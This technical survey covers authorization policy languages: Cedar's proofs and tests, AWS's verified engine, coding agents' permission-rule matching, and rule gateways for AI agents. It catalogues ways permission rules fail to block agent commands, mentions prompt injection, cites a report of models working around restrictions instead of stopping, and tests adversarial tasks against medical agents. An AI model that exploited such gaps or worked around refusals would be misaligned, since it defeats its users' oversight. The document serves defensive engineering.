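AWS describes the translation into formulas as sound and complete. Soundness means that if the solver finds no request that breaks a property, no such request exists. Completeness means that if the solver reports a violation, at least one real request breaks the property.

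Completeness was hard to achieve because of groups. In Cedar, a team can belong to another team, but membership can't be circular, so a condition that requires two teams to contain each other is never true. A simple translation would leave out the ban on circular membership, and the solver would treat such teams as possible. Stating the ban for all possible teams would fix this, but the solver can fail to reach an answer when formulas contain "for all". Cutler and colleagues state the ban only for the entities that the rules under analysis can refer to, and prove that this is enough.

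As a result, the problem is decidable, meaning that some method always reaches an answer. Zelkova, by contrast, has to allow for "unknown" as a possible result. Decidability does not guarantee speed, but on three example applications translation and solving together took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

Both guarantees are relative to the schema. A counterexample is a request that fits the schema, but the application may never produce it. A proof can stop being valid when the schema changes. In another example from Cutler and colleagues, a developer replaces one rule about a group of actions with separate rules for each named action. The two versions are equivalent until somebody adds an action to the schema as a member of one of the named actions. The old rule covers the added action, but the separate rules do not.

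The translation is a program and can contain errors. In 2024 the researchers proved it correct on paper. Torlak describes a later proof in Lean, which exposed subtle bugs in the parts that simplify formulas and track errors. Torlak also took one working day to verify five analyses that an AWS service uses. The proofs assume that the solver is correct.

The proof covers the Lean model of Cedar, but applications run a separate engine written in Rust, and only tests check that the two agree. AWS therefore overstates the proof when it writes that it ensures that results "exactly match how your policies will behave in production".

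### Testing Cedar's engine against its model

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains why Cedar has both a short, readable model in Lean and a fast engine in Rust. The team could have run the Lean program itself, but few developers know Lean, and the C code it produces is hard to debug. Tools for proving Rust code correct could not yet handle a program like theirs. The part that evaluates rules and combines the results takes 897 lines in Lean and 4,877 in Rust.

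They proved that in the model a forbid rule always wins, that nothing is allowed without a matching permit rule, and that the order of rules never matters. They also proved that evaluation always ends and that a rule accepted by the validator never causes a type error. The proof about type errors was the most involved. While working on the proofs, they found four bugs in the validator, one of which could have kept it running forever.

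A program compares the engine with the model by giving both the same randomly generated rules, data and requests. If the results differ, at least one is wrong. The program usually generates a schema first, then data that fits it, then rules and requests that use that data, because if the inputs were purely random, nearly every rule would refer to something that does not exist. Even so, 35.5% of the conditions in a typical run were just "true" or "false", so the developers added another generator to produce more varied expressions.

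Each test runs for six hours a day, in most cases on millions of inputs. Some tests check a property of the Rust code directly, without the model. Together they found 21 bugs:

| What the test checks | Bugs |
|---|---|
| The engine and the model return the same decision | 6 |
| The two versions of the validator agree | 4 |
| A rule is unchanged after the program prints it and reads it back | 6 |
| A rule is unchanged after automatic formatting | 2 |
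| Rules that pass validation cause no type errors | 3 |

Some of these bugs could have changed what a rule meant. For example, the program that reads rules misread certain patterns after `like`. The model was sometimes wrong too, as when it rejected a valid internet address that the engine accepted. An early version of Cedar could measure the length of a text, but the engine and the model counted in different units, such as bytes and visible characters. This disagreement led the developers to drop the feature, which they decided would confuse users more than help them.

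Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the tests missed. In one, the engine implemented `in` incorrectly, and the tests never produced an input that revealed it. An error there is serious because so many Cedar rules depend on `in`. The tests also missed the endless loop in the validator that the proofs had uncovered.

### Replacing AWS's engine without changing its decisions

Cedar's developers could decide what each operator should do, but the team that rebuilt the engine for AWS's older policy language had to preserve its existing behavior because customers relied on it. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes the four-year project. The engine evaluates more than a billion requests per second.

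The team first wrote a specification of what the old engine did, based on its code and documentation. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved 52 statements they expected to hold, including that a matching deny rule always leads to a refusal and that two asterisks in a row match the same text as one. They then wrote a faster version, proved that it always gives the same result as the specification, and translated it into Java with a compiler of their own.

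To check that the specification was right, the team compared their work with the old engine at every stage. Random tests found 13 differences between an early specification and the old engine. During 2023, the team ran the new engine alongside the old one on customers' requests, while the old one still made the decisions. They began with 0.1% of requests and gradually increased to 100%.

This revealed seven more differences, all due to errors or gaps in the specification. Some involved unusual wildcards or Unicode text. In another case, the team had left milliseconds out of dates and times because policy changes take seconds to spread through the cloud. The old engine compared milliseconds, so some decisions differed.

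The eighth version made the same decisions as the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests, and AWS put it into service in early 2024. AWS then ran the old engine alongside it for a month and found no further differences. The new engine is about three times as fast.

The comparison shows that the two engines agree, which is what AWS needed, but a rule that surprised its author under the old engine will still do so under the new one. The proof also takes the request the engine receives as given, so it would not have prevented the fault Stedi found, where AWS gave the engine the wrong labels.

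The method also takes a lot of work. The specification and proofs total 11,570 lines, about four times the length of the verified program. Small, unrelated changes often broke existing proofs, and repairing them delayed releases by up to 14 days until the team reorganized the most fragile proofs.

### What the restrictions cost

Cedar lacks some features that policy writers would find useful. *Add basic all? and any? operators* (2023) proposed operators that test whether every member of a set, or at least one, meets a condition. Cedar's developers accepted the proposal in November 2023 but rejected it in May 2024 because they had found that a solver could not analyze even a revised version.

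Suppose the workshop allows a group booking only if everyone in the group is at least 18. The rejected operator would have let the author put this check in the rule. Without it, the application can check the ages itself and send Cedar a field called `allAdults`. The validator can confirm that the field exists and is either true or false, and the solver considers both values, but neither examines how the application computed the value. If the application sets `allAdults` to true for an empty list, it makes the same mistake as `ForAllValues` in an allow rule, but no policy tool will find it.

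Some features are delayed rather than left out. apg and khieta (2024) proposed adding dates and times to Cedar, but another contributor objected that the solver would need "for all" formulas to exclude impossible dates. A later design avoided this problem, and Cedar's Go version now includes dates and durations.

The validator also rejects some rules that would run without trouble. In an example from Cedar's collected design proposals, a rule compares a file's owner with an administrator's account in some cases and with the requester in others. The strict validator rejects this rule because one expression in it can produce two types of entity.

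The same collection describes a production error that began in application code. An application using Cedar tried to reject certain data by looking for names that ended in `::Action`. But Cedar also accepted names with spaces around the colons, so the check missed some of the data. Since June 2023, Cedar has rejected such spaces when an application passes it a name as text.

The developers left the spaces legal inside rules. If they had banned spaces there too, an existing forbid rule with an accidental space would have started causing an error, and Cedar would have skipped the rule.

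A more expressive language can still leave some logic outside the policy. Rego can express more than Cedar, but it has no built-in notion of membership that passes through several groups. Cutler and colleagues found that Rego rules that computed this membership became much slower as the data grew. The rules run faster if the application computes all the memberships beforehand, but then that logic is also outside the policy. Cutler and colleagues also expect that a full analyzer for Rego would be difficult to build, because Rego is based on Datalog, and no program can decide in every case whether two Datalog programs are equivalent.

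Cedar's documentation advises developers to put all authorization logic in their policies, but they can do so only as far as the language allows. It also says that writing the policies correctly is "ultimately the user's responsibility", as is writing a schema that fits the application's data. If the housing association's author types `Group::"staff"` in a rule meant for the board, every member of staff can read the board's papers. The rule still passes validation, applies to real requests and need not duplicate any other rule.

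## How coding agents match their permission rules

A coding agent is a program that lets a language model work on software by reading files, editing them and running commands. The model can only request these actions, using tool calls, which are structured messages that name a tool and its inputs, such as the command `npm test`. The program checks each call against permission rules before carrying it out. In its Claude Code documentation, Anthropic contrasts these rules with written instructions, such as those in a project's `CLAUDE.md` file, which shape what the model tries to do but not what the program allows.

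Besides "allow" and "deny", these engines can return "ask", which pauses the agent until the user decides. If nobody is there to answer, Gemini CLI treats "ask" as "deny".

Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all have published matching rules. Gemini CLI is now mainly a product for companies. It stopped serving consumer accounts on June 18, 2026, according to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*. Google's *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI* (2026) names Antigravity CLI as its successor.

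### What each engine compares

| | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the engine compares | the text of the command | the command as a list of arguments | the tool's inputs as JSON text |
| What the author writes | text with `*` | the first items of the list | a prefix or a regular expression |
| Which rule wins | deny, then ask, then allow | the strictest match | the highest priority |

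In Claude Code, a rule such as `Bash(npm test *)` applies to commands run in the Bash shell. The `*` stands for any text, including spaces, and a rule without it matches one exact command. Before matching, the engine splits a compound command, such as `npm test && git push`, into its parts and removes certain prefixes that only run another command, such as `timeout 30`. The whole command runs without a prompt only if every part is allowed, but a deny or ask rule applies if any part matches.

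Codex compares commands with rules as lists of items rather than as text. OpenAI's *Rules* explains that the pattern `["git", "add"]` matches any command whose first two items are "git" and "add". Each item has to match completely, so a rule for `ls` does not cover `lsof`. The order has to match too, so OpenAI's example rule for `gh pr view` does not match a command with an option between `pr` and `view`.

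Codex splits a script into individual commands only if it consists of plain words joined by simple operators. It treats a script with more advanced features as a single command, so rules for the commands inside it do not apply. OpenAI calls this conservative, which is true for allow rules because the script gets no automatic approval. But a rule that forbids one of those commands does not match the script either, so the outcome depends on any other rules, the user's approval settings and the sandbox (limits enforced by the operating system).

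Gemini CLI converts a tool's inputs to JSON, a standard text format, and tests a regular expression on the result. The command `git status` becomes `{"command":"git status"}`. According to Google's *Policy engine*, an author can write a simple prefix, which the engine turns into a regular expression, or write the expression directly. If the author writes the expression, the engine puts `"command":"` in front of it, so the pattern already starts at the beginning of the command. Google advises against adding `^` as a precaution, because `^` refers to the start of the JSON text and the rule would never match.

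### Which rule wins

Claude Code looks for a matching deny rule, then an ask rule, then an allow rule, and stops at the first match. Codex collects all matching rules and applies the strictest. The two methods give the same result because Claude Code's order runs from strictest to most permissive. If *Q* is the set of requests that match an ask rule, the agent can run *A* minus *D* minus *Q* without a prompt. In both products, a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule.

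In Gemini CLI it can. Authors give each rule a priority from 0 to 999, and the engine computes

final priority = base number of the tier + priority / 1000.

The tier reflects where the rule comes from. Users' rules have base number 4 and administrators' rules have 5. A user's rule with priority 100 therefore gets 4.1, and an administrator's rule with priority 20 gets 5.02 and wins. Google's worked examples further down the same page give 3.1 and 4.02 for these two rules, probably because Google later added a tier for extensions. The administrator's rule wins with either set of numbers.

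Docker's *Permissions* describes a third scheme, for agents built with Docker's software. It uses the same three lists as Claude Code but checks the allow list before the ask list.

| Rules | Command | Claude Code and Codex | Gemini CLI | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny `git push`, allow `git push staging` | `git push staging` | deny | higher priority wins | deny |
| Ask before any `git` command, allow `git status` | `git status` | ask | higher priority wins | allow |

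An author who moves the second pair of rules from Claude Code to Docker's agents loses the prompt without getting an error.

An agent's general settings can also change how its rules apply. In Gemini CLI's "yolo" mode, the agent runs every tool without asking. In earlier versions, this mode ignored the details of the allow list, so an entry that permitted only the harmless command `echo` permitted any command. Miggo's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* reproduces Google's advisory, which describes the risk for automated jobs that process text from strangers. Google fixed the fault in version 0.39.1.

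In Claude Code, deny rules take precedence over the user's hooks, which are scripts that run before a tool call. However, an installed "mod", a kind of add-on, can approve a call that a deny rule refuses if the computer has no centrally managed settings and the user has no team or enterprise login.

A correct rule can also fail because the engine doesn't read the file it is in. Google warns that Gemini CLI policies stored in a project's own folder currently have no effect, and Claude Code ignores `.claudeignore` files. Claude Code applies a project's allow rules only after the user confirms that they trust the folder, but it applies the project's deny and ask rules immediately because those can only restrict the agent.

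### Where a natural reading fails

All the rules in the next table are for Claude Code, whose documentation describes its exceptions in unusual detail. The number of rows therefore doesn't indicate how its design compares with the others. In path rules, `**` matches across folders.

| Rule in Claude Code | Likely reading | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Allow `Bash(ls*)` | `ls` with any options | also allows other programs whose names begin with "ls", such as `lsof` |
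| Allow `Bash(ls *)` | `ls` followed by something | `ls` with or without options, but not `lsof` |
| Allow `Bash(git * main)` | one or two git commands on the branch `main` | every kind of git command that ends in "main", with any options |
| Deny `Bash(aws *)` and allow `Bash(aws s3 ls)` | no AWS commands except this one | no AWS commands |
| Deny `Read(/secrets/**)`, in the user's own settings | a folder called `secrets` at the top of the disk or the project | a folder called `secrets` inside the user's `.claude` folder |
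| Deny `Write(docs/**)` | no writing in `docs` | never matches; the author needs `Edit(docs/**)` |
| Deny `Glob(docs/**)` | no searching for files in `docs` | never matches; the author needs `Read(docs/**)` |
| Allow `Edit(src/**)` | any folder called `src` | only the `src` folder directly inside the current folder |
| Deny `Edit(src/**)` | the same folders as the allow rule | `src` folders at any depth |
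| Deny `Agent(model:*)` | no helper agents, whatever their model | blocks only calls that specify a model |
| Deny `WebFetch(domain:*.example.com)` | the whole site | subdomains, but not `example.com` itself |
| Allow `WebFetch(domain:*)` | the same as `WebFetch` | also opens the sandbox's network access to those domains |
| Ask `Bash`, with the sandbox on and its other settings unchanged | a prompt before every command | most sandboxed commands run without a prompt |

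The first row repeats the photography club's mistake of leaving out a delimiter. Claude Code already runs `ls` without asking, because it is on a built-in list of read-only commands, so adding `Bash(ls*)` does very little except allow other programs whose names start with `ls`. The mistake is easy to make. UT Austin's course slides, *Permissions and sandboxing*, recommend `Bash(ls*)` in a student's first set of rules. This is unlikely to do much harm, since `lsof` only lists open files, but the same pattern with a different command name could be serious.

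The leading slash is likely to mislead experienced authors most, because on Linux and macOS a path that starts with a slash normally begins at the root directory. In Claude Code, it begins at a folder associated with the settings file. For a project's settings, that is the folder the agent works in, so `Read(/secrets/**)` protects the project's secrets. If the author moves the rule to their personal settings to protect every project, it protects none of them, because the path now begins at a different folder. A path from the root directory needs two slashes.

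Claude Code checks all file changes against Edit rules and all reading against Read rules, so `Write(docs/**)` has no effect, even though Claude Code has a tool called Write. Rules of this form do work in Cursor's command-line agent, whose documentation lists `Write(**/*.key)` as an example of a deny rule. Someone who copies that rule into Claude Code gets no protection from it.

### Rules that change meaning between lists

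Claude Code often applies the same text more narrowly in an allow rule than in a deny rule. If a project has a folder `secrets` and an older copy in `old-site/secrets`, a deny rule for `Read(secrets/**)` covers both, while an allow rule with the same text covers only the first. For a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another file, an allow rule applies only if both the link and its target match, but a deny rule applies if either does. If the path in a rule is not a valid pattern, a deny rule still blocks access to that exact path, while an allow rule permits nothing.

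Each of these choices makes *A* smaller or *D* larger, so a misunderstanding is more likely to cause an unintended deny than an unintended allow. But nobody can tell which files a pattern covers without checking which list it is in.

The different depths also apply only to patterns with a single folder name. If the theater's developer decides that only the keys need protection and changes the deny rule to `Read(secrets/keys/**)`, the rule no longer covers the older copy in `old-site/secrets/keys`, an effect the developer didn't intend.

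The order of rules within a list usually doesn't matter, but it does for exceptions to deny rules for files. Suppose a deny list contains `Read(*.env)` followed by the exception `Read(!sample.env)`. Together, the two rules block every file ending in `.env` except `sample.env`. If the exception comes first, it has no effect.

Products also differ in how read and write rules affect each other. In Claude Code, a deny rule for reading a file also stops the agent's Edit and Write tools from changing it. In Google's Antigravity, a rule for writing can also affect reading, according to a user's post on Google's forum, *Permission Implicit Coverage (write_file overriding explicit read_file) & Endless Spinning UI Bug*. The user wanted the agent to read files freely and ask before changing them, but the ask rule for writing overrode the permission to read.

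### Fields the model leaves out

The rule `Agent(model:*)` concerns subagents, which are helpers the main agent can start for part of a task. Like the workshop's rule against suspended members, it does not apply when the field it checks is missing. But here the model that makes the request also determines which optional inputs to include, so an ordinary call may not contain the `model` field.

The engine also compares the value exactly as the model wrote it. A rule for `Agent(model:opus)` matches `opus` but not the full identifier of that model. An author who wants no subagents can deny `Agent` without parentheses, which hides the tool from the model. Gemini CLI does the same for a tool that a rule denies in all cases.

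Claude Code accepts rules of this kind only in the deny and ask lists because, according to Anthropic, an approved value for one input does not make the whole call safe.

Tool names can also be ambiguous. Many agents connect to outside services through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and an engine builds a tool's full name from the names of the service and the tool. Gemini CLI joins the two with underscores and splits the result at the first underscore after `mcp_`. If a service is called `my_server`, the engine parses the service name as `my`, and policies for that service can fail silently. Google tells users to avoid underscores in these names and to put the service in a separate field of the rule. GitHub's subject strings had a similar problem with hyphens.

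### A deny rule that ended in a space

In issue 20355 of the Gemini CLI project, a user reported that the engine had not blocked a command that matched a deny rule. The contributor Famous077 (2026) proposed a fix in pull request 20760, *Fix(policy): fix commandPrefix matching by preserving spaces and hyphens in regex patterns*. Its example is a rule that denies commands beginning with `git branch -d `, which delete a branch. The prefix ends in a space, which a careful author might include to avoid matching longer words.

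But the engine already checks for a space or a quotation mark after the prefix. This rule's prefix ended in a space, so the engine looked for a second one, which a normal command doesn't have. According to the proposal, the agent then ran the command without any message. The proposal attributes this mainly to backslashes that the engine inserted before spaces and hyphens. In JavaScript's default regular expression mode, however, a backslash before a space has no effect, so the duplicate check is the more likely cause. The proposal would have removed that check for prefixes that end in a space.

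Google did not merge the proposal. A bot closed it on March 15, 2026, because it had been open for 14 days without a label inviting outside help. It had received only automated reviews, so the closure is not evidence that the report was wrong. It is unclear whether Google fixed the fault in some other way.

Users could have learned the faulty form from the manual. An earlier version of Google's *Policy engine* used the prefix `"git "`, with the space, in several examples. It also gave `^git (commit|push)` as a sample expression, although a note beside it explained that `^` applies to the full JSON text. The newer version contains neither the prefix nor the expression.

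Another change to the same code nearly introduced the opposite fault. When a user approves an action "for all future sessions", Gemini CLI can write a rule for that specific file. In *fix(policy): remove unnecessary escapeRegex from pattern builders*, spencer426 (2026) proposed removing the step that marks special characters in file names as literal, arguing that the conversion to JSON already handled them. An automated review also called the step redundant. A human reviewer then ran a test and found that it was necessary, because JSON and regular expressions have different special characters. Without it, approval for `foo.ts` would also have covered `fooXts`. The developer restored the step before Google merged the change on March 11, 2026.

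A program that writes rules for its user can make the same mistakes as a person, but it can also avoid some of them. For example, Claude Code marks special characters as literal in the file paths it saves, but not in rules that people type.

### Tests and warnings for authors

Codex lets an author attach example commands to a rule, with those it should match under `match` and those it should not under `not_match`. Codex checks both lists when it loads the rules. An author can also preview how rules apply to a command with `codex execpolicy check`, which takes the command and one or more rule files and reports the strictest decision and the rules that matched.

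The preview can catch errors that the examples cannot, because the examples test one rule at a time. Each rule for the AWS commands matches exactly what its author expects, so the examples would pass. Only the combination is surprising, and a preview of the permitted command against both rules would show the refusal.

In Codex, a rule's `decision` field defaults to `allow` if the author leaves it out. An author who lists a dangerous command and forgets to set the field to `forbidden` therefore permits the command to run outside the sandbox without a prompt. The rule's examples would still pass, because they test only the pattern. The preview would show `allow`, but only if the author runs it.

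Claude Code checks some rules when it starts. Anthropic documents warnings for three kinds of error:

- a deny or ask rule for a tool that does not exist
- a rule such as `Bash(command:rm *)`, which tries to treat the command as an ordinary input and which Claude Code ignores
- an allow rule with a `*` before the word that determines what the program does, as in `Bash(git * main)`

The check for unknown tools skips any name that contains an underscore. MCP tool names always contain underscores, so a misspelled deny rule for an outside service gets no warning. The check also skips allow rules, but this matters less because a misspelled allow rule causes extra prompts, which the user will notice.

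Codex's examples work only for commands. The last column below shows what a similar example would need to include to expose each error in Claude Code.

| Rule | Startup warning | Example that would expose the error |
|---|---|---|
| Allow `Bash(ls*)` | none documented | `lsof` should not match |
| Allow `Bash(git * main)` | yes | an unrelated git command ending in "main" should not match |
| Deny `Read(/secrets/**)`, in the user's own settings | none documented | any file in the project's `secrets` folder should match |
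| Deny `Write(docs/**)` or `Glob(docs/**)` | none documented | any file in `docs` should match |
| Allow `Edit(src/**)` | none documented | a file in a nested `src` folder should match |
| Deny `Agent(model:*)` | none documented | a call that specifies no model should match |

The rules with `Write`, `Glob` and the leading slash match nothing the author has in mind, so they would fail on the first example anyone thought of. Even one routine example per rule would be worth the effort to catch those errors. Examples would reveal the problems with `ls*` and the missing model only to an author who already suspected them, and the developers who spoke to Michael and colleagues about regular expressions had trouble imagining unusual inputs.

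An update can also change what a rule means. In Claude Code, for example, a deny rule for reading a file did not block the Write tool until version 2.1.228. A rule's author could rerun saved examples after each update, but a warning at startup doesn't depend on the author remembering to do so.

### Text matching and the operating system

All three engines check the text of a command rather than what it does when it runs. There is usually more than one way to start a program, and a program can itself start others or open files. Anthropic therefore says a deny or ask rule for Bash covers the form Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Similarly, file rules apply to the agent's own file tools and to commands Claude Code recognizes, but not to every program a command might start.

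Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, tested 1,709 lists of denied commands from GitHub and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% of them did not fully block the operations they were meant to. A refusal also doesn't always end the attempt. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its models sometimes worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

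Anthropic recommends sandboxing for limits that must hold no matter how a command is written. The operating system then restricts which files and network addresses the command, and any program it starts, can reach. According to UT Austin's slides, a common misunderstanding is that a deny rule for a deletion command means the agent can never delete files. The slides also point out that Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. OpenAI's *Codex* describes a sandbox that typically limits the agent to the current project, with network access off by default.

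Codex and Claude Code connect permission rules to the sandbox differently. In Codex, an allow rule lets a command run outside the sandbox, so an overly broad pattern removes both the prompt and the operating system's protection. In Claude Code, an allow rule for a command mainly removes the prompt. But its sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start, so the agent's own tools for reading and editing files still depend on the permission rules.

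Someone also has to write a sandbox's policy. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that in Codex's network rules, `**.example.com` includes `example.com` itself but `*.example.com` does not. The operating system will reliably enforce whichever pattern the author typed, even if the author meant the other.

Asking the user is the other fallback, but it depends on people reading the prompts. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents, including Codex. They found that most relied on frequent prompts, and they cite earlier research in which people who faced too many prompts often granted too much. The alternative they saw, review by another AI model, gave users little insight or control. A rule that is slightly too narrow therefore has a drawback even when it only adds a prompt.

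### What the rules can express

Some restrictions developers want have no equivalent in the rule language. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, collected 481 public `CLAUDE.md` files, in which developers write instructions for Claude Code in ordinary language. A program picked out sentences with words such as "never" or "only", and a language model classed 870 of them as security rules. The model judged that a built-in control, such as a permission rule or sandbox setting, could fully enforce 144 of these rules (16.6%) without extra code.

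Two security practitioners then independently checked a sample of 180 sentences and resolved their disagreements. Their stricter standard gave an estimate of 4.4% (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 6.7%). The language model had often accepted a control that covered the right command but not the condition attached to it. For example, a rule can block `npm publish` or require approval before it runs, but it cannot allow the command only when the team is releasing a new version. A permission rule also cannot enforce "never commit secrets", because it does not check file contents.

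The sample came from a GitHub search that ranks results by relevance, and the program found about two-thirds of the security rules in the files, so the percentages describe only the rules it found. They do not measure the share of rules that go unenforced, because a team may enforce rules with other tools that do not appear in the file.

Even the 4.4% may overstate the protection. One of Yan's examples of a full match is "do not run rails credentials", which a deny rule for that command can express. Anthropic says such a rule covers the command in its usual form.

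## Translating written instructions into rules for agents

A newer approach starts from instructions in ordinary language, like those in a `CLAUDE.md` file, rather than from hand-written patterns. A language model drafts formal rules from the instructions, and a program checks the drafts. The agent's tool calls then pass through a server called a gateway, which applies the rules to each call.

This saves work but adds a step where the meaning can change. The text is at least written down, though, so people can compare *E* with it.

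### Cedar rules at a gateway

AWS offers this arrangement as Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, part of its service for running agents. It became generally available on March 3, 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Authors can write rules in Cedar or describe them in ordinary language for the service to convert to Cedar.

The gateway evaluates each call outside the agent's code because AWS treats the language model as untrusted. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that a model can make mistakes or follow commands planted in the data it reads, which is known as prompt injection. The gateway denies calls by default, as is usual in Cedar.

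Customers can have the gateway enforce its decisions or only log them, and AWS suggests using the log-only mode to test a policy before enforcing it. Like user complaints, logs mainly reveal unintended denials, because an unintended allow looks like any other permitted call.

AWS also checks drafted rules against the tools' schema and flags rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. A solver can prove from the rule alone that it is impossible to satisfy, for example because no refund is both below $100 and above $500. Whether a rule is too permissive depends on what its author wants. A rule that lets everyone call a tool with any input may be right for a tool that looks up opening hours.

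### Rules that depend on earlier calls

Cedar evaluates one request at a time, but a payment may be acceptable only after an approval. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) explains that conventional applications fix the order of actions in their code, while an agent chooses the order as it works. AWS therefore created Dogwood, a policy language whose rules can refer to an agent's earlier calls. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that the language is open source.

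Suppose the community workshop has an agent that issues electronic keys to its machines. The agent should issue a key only if it has checked the member's booking in the past hour:

```
permit (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"issue_key", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h AgentCore::Action::"check_booking"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.member: context.input.member,
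    output.valid: true
  }
};
```

The condition checks for an earlier event in the same session, a completed booking check that found a valid booking for the same member. The event must be a `response`, which AWS records when a tool completes a call. AWS records an error instead when a rule refuses the call or the tool fails. A request event exists before the tool has done anything.

AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* shows how a rule that matches the wrong event can block an action forever. In its example, an agent has to wait a minute after each transfer before making another. The rule has to check for an earlier response, because if it checked for a request, it would match the request under decision and refuse every transfer. Similarly, if no permit rule covers the prerequisite booking check, the engine refuses the check and records an error, so no member ever gets a key.

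AWS's explanations differ on whether a refused call leaves a request event. The documentation says AWS records one "for each authorized request" and records a refused call as an error. But in AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, refused calls count toward limits that add up requests. The two are consistent only if "authorized" means "submitted for authorization". The difference affects a rule that refuses transfers once the total for the past 12 hours exceeds $50,000:

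| Call | If refused calls count | If they do not count |
|---|---|---|
| First transfer, $60,000 | refuse | refuse |
| Second transfer a minute later, $100 | refuse | allow |

Two other samples in the documentation appear to contain mistakes. One searches the `body` of a transfer for account numbers, but the transfer tool has no input called `body`. A schema check should catch this. The other is meant to permit a balance lookup only after two transfers to the same customer, but it compares the account number in each transfer with the customer number in the lookup. Both are text, so the rule would pass a schema check, but unless the bank uses the same number for both, the engine will refuse every lookup.

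Dogwood also limits what authors can require. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives a maximum window of 24 hours, so authors cannot set a monthly spending limit. The history covers one session, and AWS warns that a limit on the number of calls does not carry over to the next.

### Turning a policy document into Dogwood

AWS's authoring service first splits a document into self-contained rules. It sets aside those the policy engine cannot enforce and translates the rest, using names from the agent's tool definitions. Dogwood's tools then check that each draft is well formed and that every name exists. If a draft fails, the service translates the rule again using the error messages.

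AWS gives four examples of rules that the service should set aside:

| Written rule | Obstacle |
|---|---|
| Act in the customer's best financial interest | it concerns no particular action |
| Remove Social Security numbers from a description before storing it | the engine can refuse a call but cannot change it |
| No wire transfers on weekends or bank holidays | Dogwood has no days of the week and no holiday calendar |
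| At most ten transfers a day across all of a customer's sessions | the history covers one session |

This matters because a forced translation could pass every check and still enforce the wrong thing.

Rules that the engine can enforce may still be ambiguous. "No more than three transfers per hour" could apply to a caller or to an account. A cap on money "transferred" might include failed attempts, and in AWS's example the service counted them. AWS tells authors to settle such points in the text and then compare each rule with its sentence, because validation "doesn't confirm that the policy says what its author meant".

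Checking each sentence against its own rule can miss an error that involves two rules. One of AWS's examples says the agent must not start a transfer unless it has verified the caller's identity for that account in the past 15 minutes. The service translates this prohibition into a permit rule, which works on its own because the engine refuses requests by default. But one matching permit is enough to allow a request unless a forbid rule blocks it. If another sentence produced a permit for all transfers under $100, those transfers would need no identity check. Each sentence would still match its rule, so the author would find the gap only by reading the two rules together. A forbid rule with an exception for verified callers would require the check for the smaller transfers too.

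### A test with medical records

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, tested a similar process on agents that read and update medical records. It has four parts:

1. A program builds a Cedar schema from the definitions of the agent's tools.
2. The generator, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, drafts Cedar rules from the agent's instructions, the tool definitions and a policy document.
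3. The hard critic uses Cedar's own tools to find errors in syntax, names that are not in the schema, rules with no effect and rules that conflict. The generator gets up to three more attempts.
4. The soft critic consists of two steps, a judge and a verifier, which both use Gemini 2.5 Flash. It assesses whether the rules match the text.

The test tasks came from MedAgentBench, a benchmark that has no safety policy. In earlier work, Hong and colleagues had created one with 88 rules. GPT-5.2 drafted it, and the researchers expanded it through a hazard analysis and programmed 23 of the rules by hand. The policy is therefore synthetic and does not represent any hospital's intentions.

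Mondl and colleagues write that their Cedar rules cover more of the policy than those 23, but do not say how many of the 88 the rules cover. Four of the document's eight sections produced no rules because they concern matters such as how the agent presents itself. The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.7 convert constraints in the code of Hong and colleagues' tools into rules. Of the 29 forbid rules that applied to at least one call in the test, 15 came from the policy document and 14 from the tools' code.

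The published rules show how much a translation can add to a text or leave out:

- The policy asks the agent to retrieve only what it needs. The Cedar rule refuses requests for more than 50 records, a number that is not in the policy. According to a comment in the code, legitimate requests typically ask for ten or fewer, but the rule applied 139 times.
- The policy asks the agent to confirm whether a duplicate entry is intended. The Cedar rule forbids duplicates altogether, because the recorded runs contain no such confirmations.
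- Before prescribing a drug, the agent needs the user's confirmation that somebody has checked for allergies. The Cedar rule relies on a field that separate code sets when it finds words such as "reviewed" or "verified" in the user's messages. Cedar's tools cannot check that code.
- The first rule permits everything. A tool that no forbid rule mentions is therefore open to the agent, the opposite of AgentCore's default.

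Two more rules require the user's confirmation before any change to a record. They use the same field but handle its absence differently:

| Confirmation field | Rule about restating the patient's identity | Rule about confirming the change |
|---|---|---|
| true | does not apply | does not apply |
| false | refuse | refuse |
| missing | does not apply | refuse |

This is the missing-field problem again, in rules that a model helped to write. It made no difference in this test, where each of the two rules applied 416 times.

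### What the block rate measures

Mondl and colleagues ran their rules on recorded agent runs and counted the runs in which the rules refused at least one call. Some agents sent raw web requests, some used tools with defined inputs, and some used those tools with the 23 hand-coded rules in force. The adversarial tasks were designed to get the agent to break the policy. The last column of the table is the difference between the other two.

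| Tasks and setup | All runs blocked | Runs that attempted a write | Other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, raw requests | 91 of 300 | 89 of 89 | 2 of 211 |
| Ordinary, defined tools | 173 of 300 | 79 of 84 | 94 of 216 |
| Ordinary, hand-coded rules | 167 of 300 | 85 of 86 | 82 of 214 |
| Adversarial, raw requests | 36 of 50 | 34 of 34 | 2 of 16 |
| Adversarial, defined tools | 41 of 50 | 33 of 33 | 8 of 17 |
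| Adversarial, hand-coded rules | 42 of 49 | 32 of 32 | 10 of 17 |

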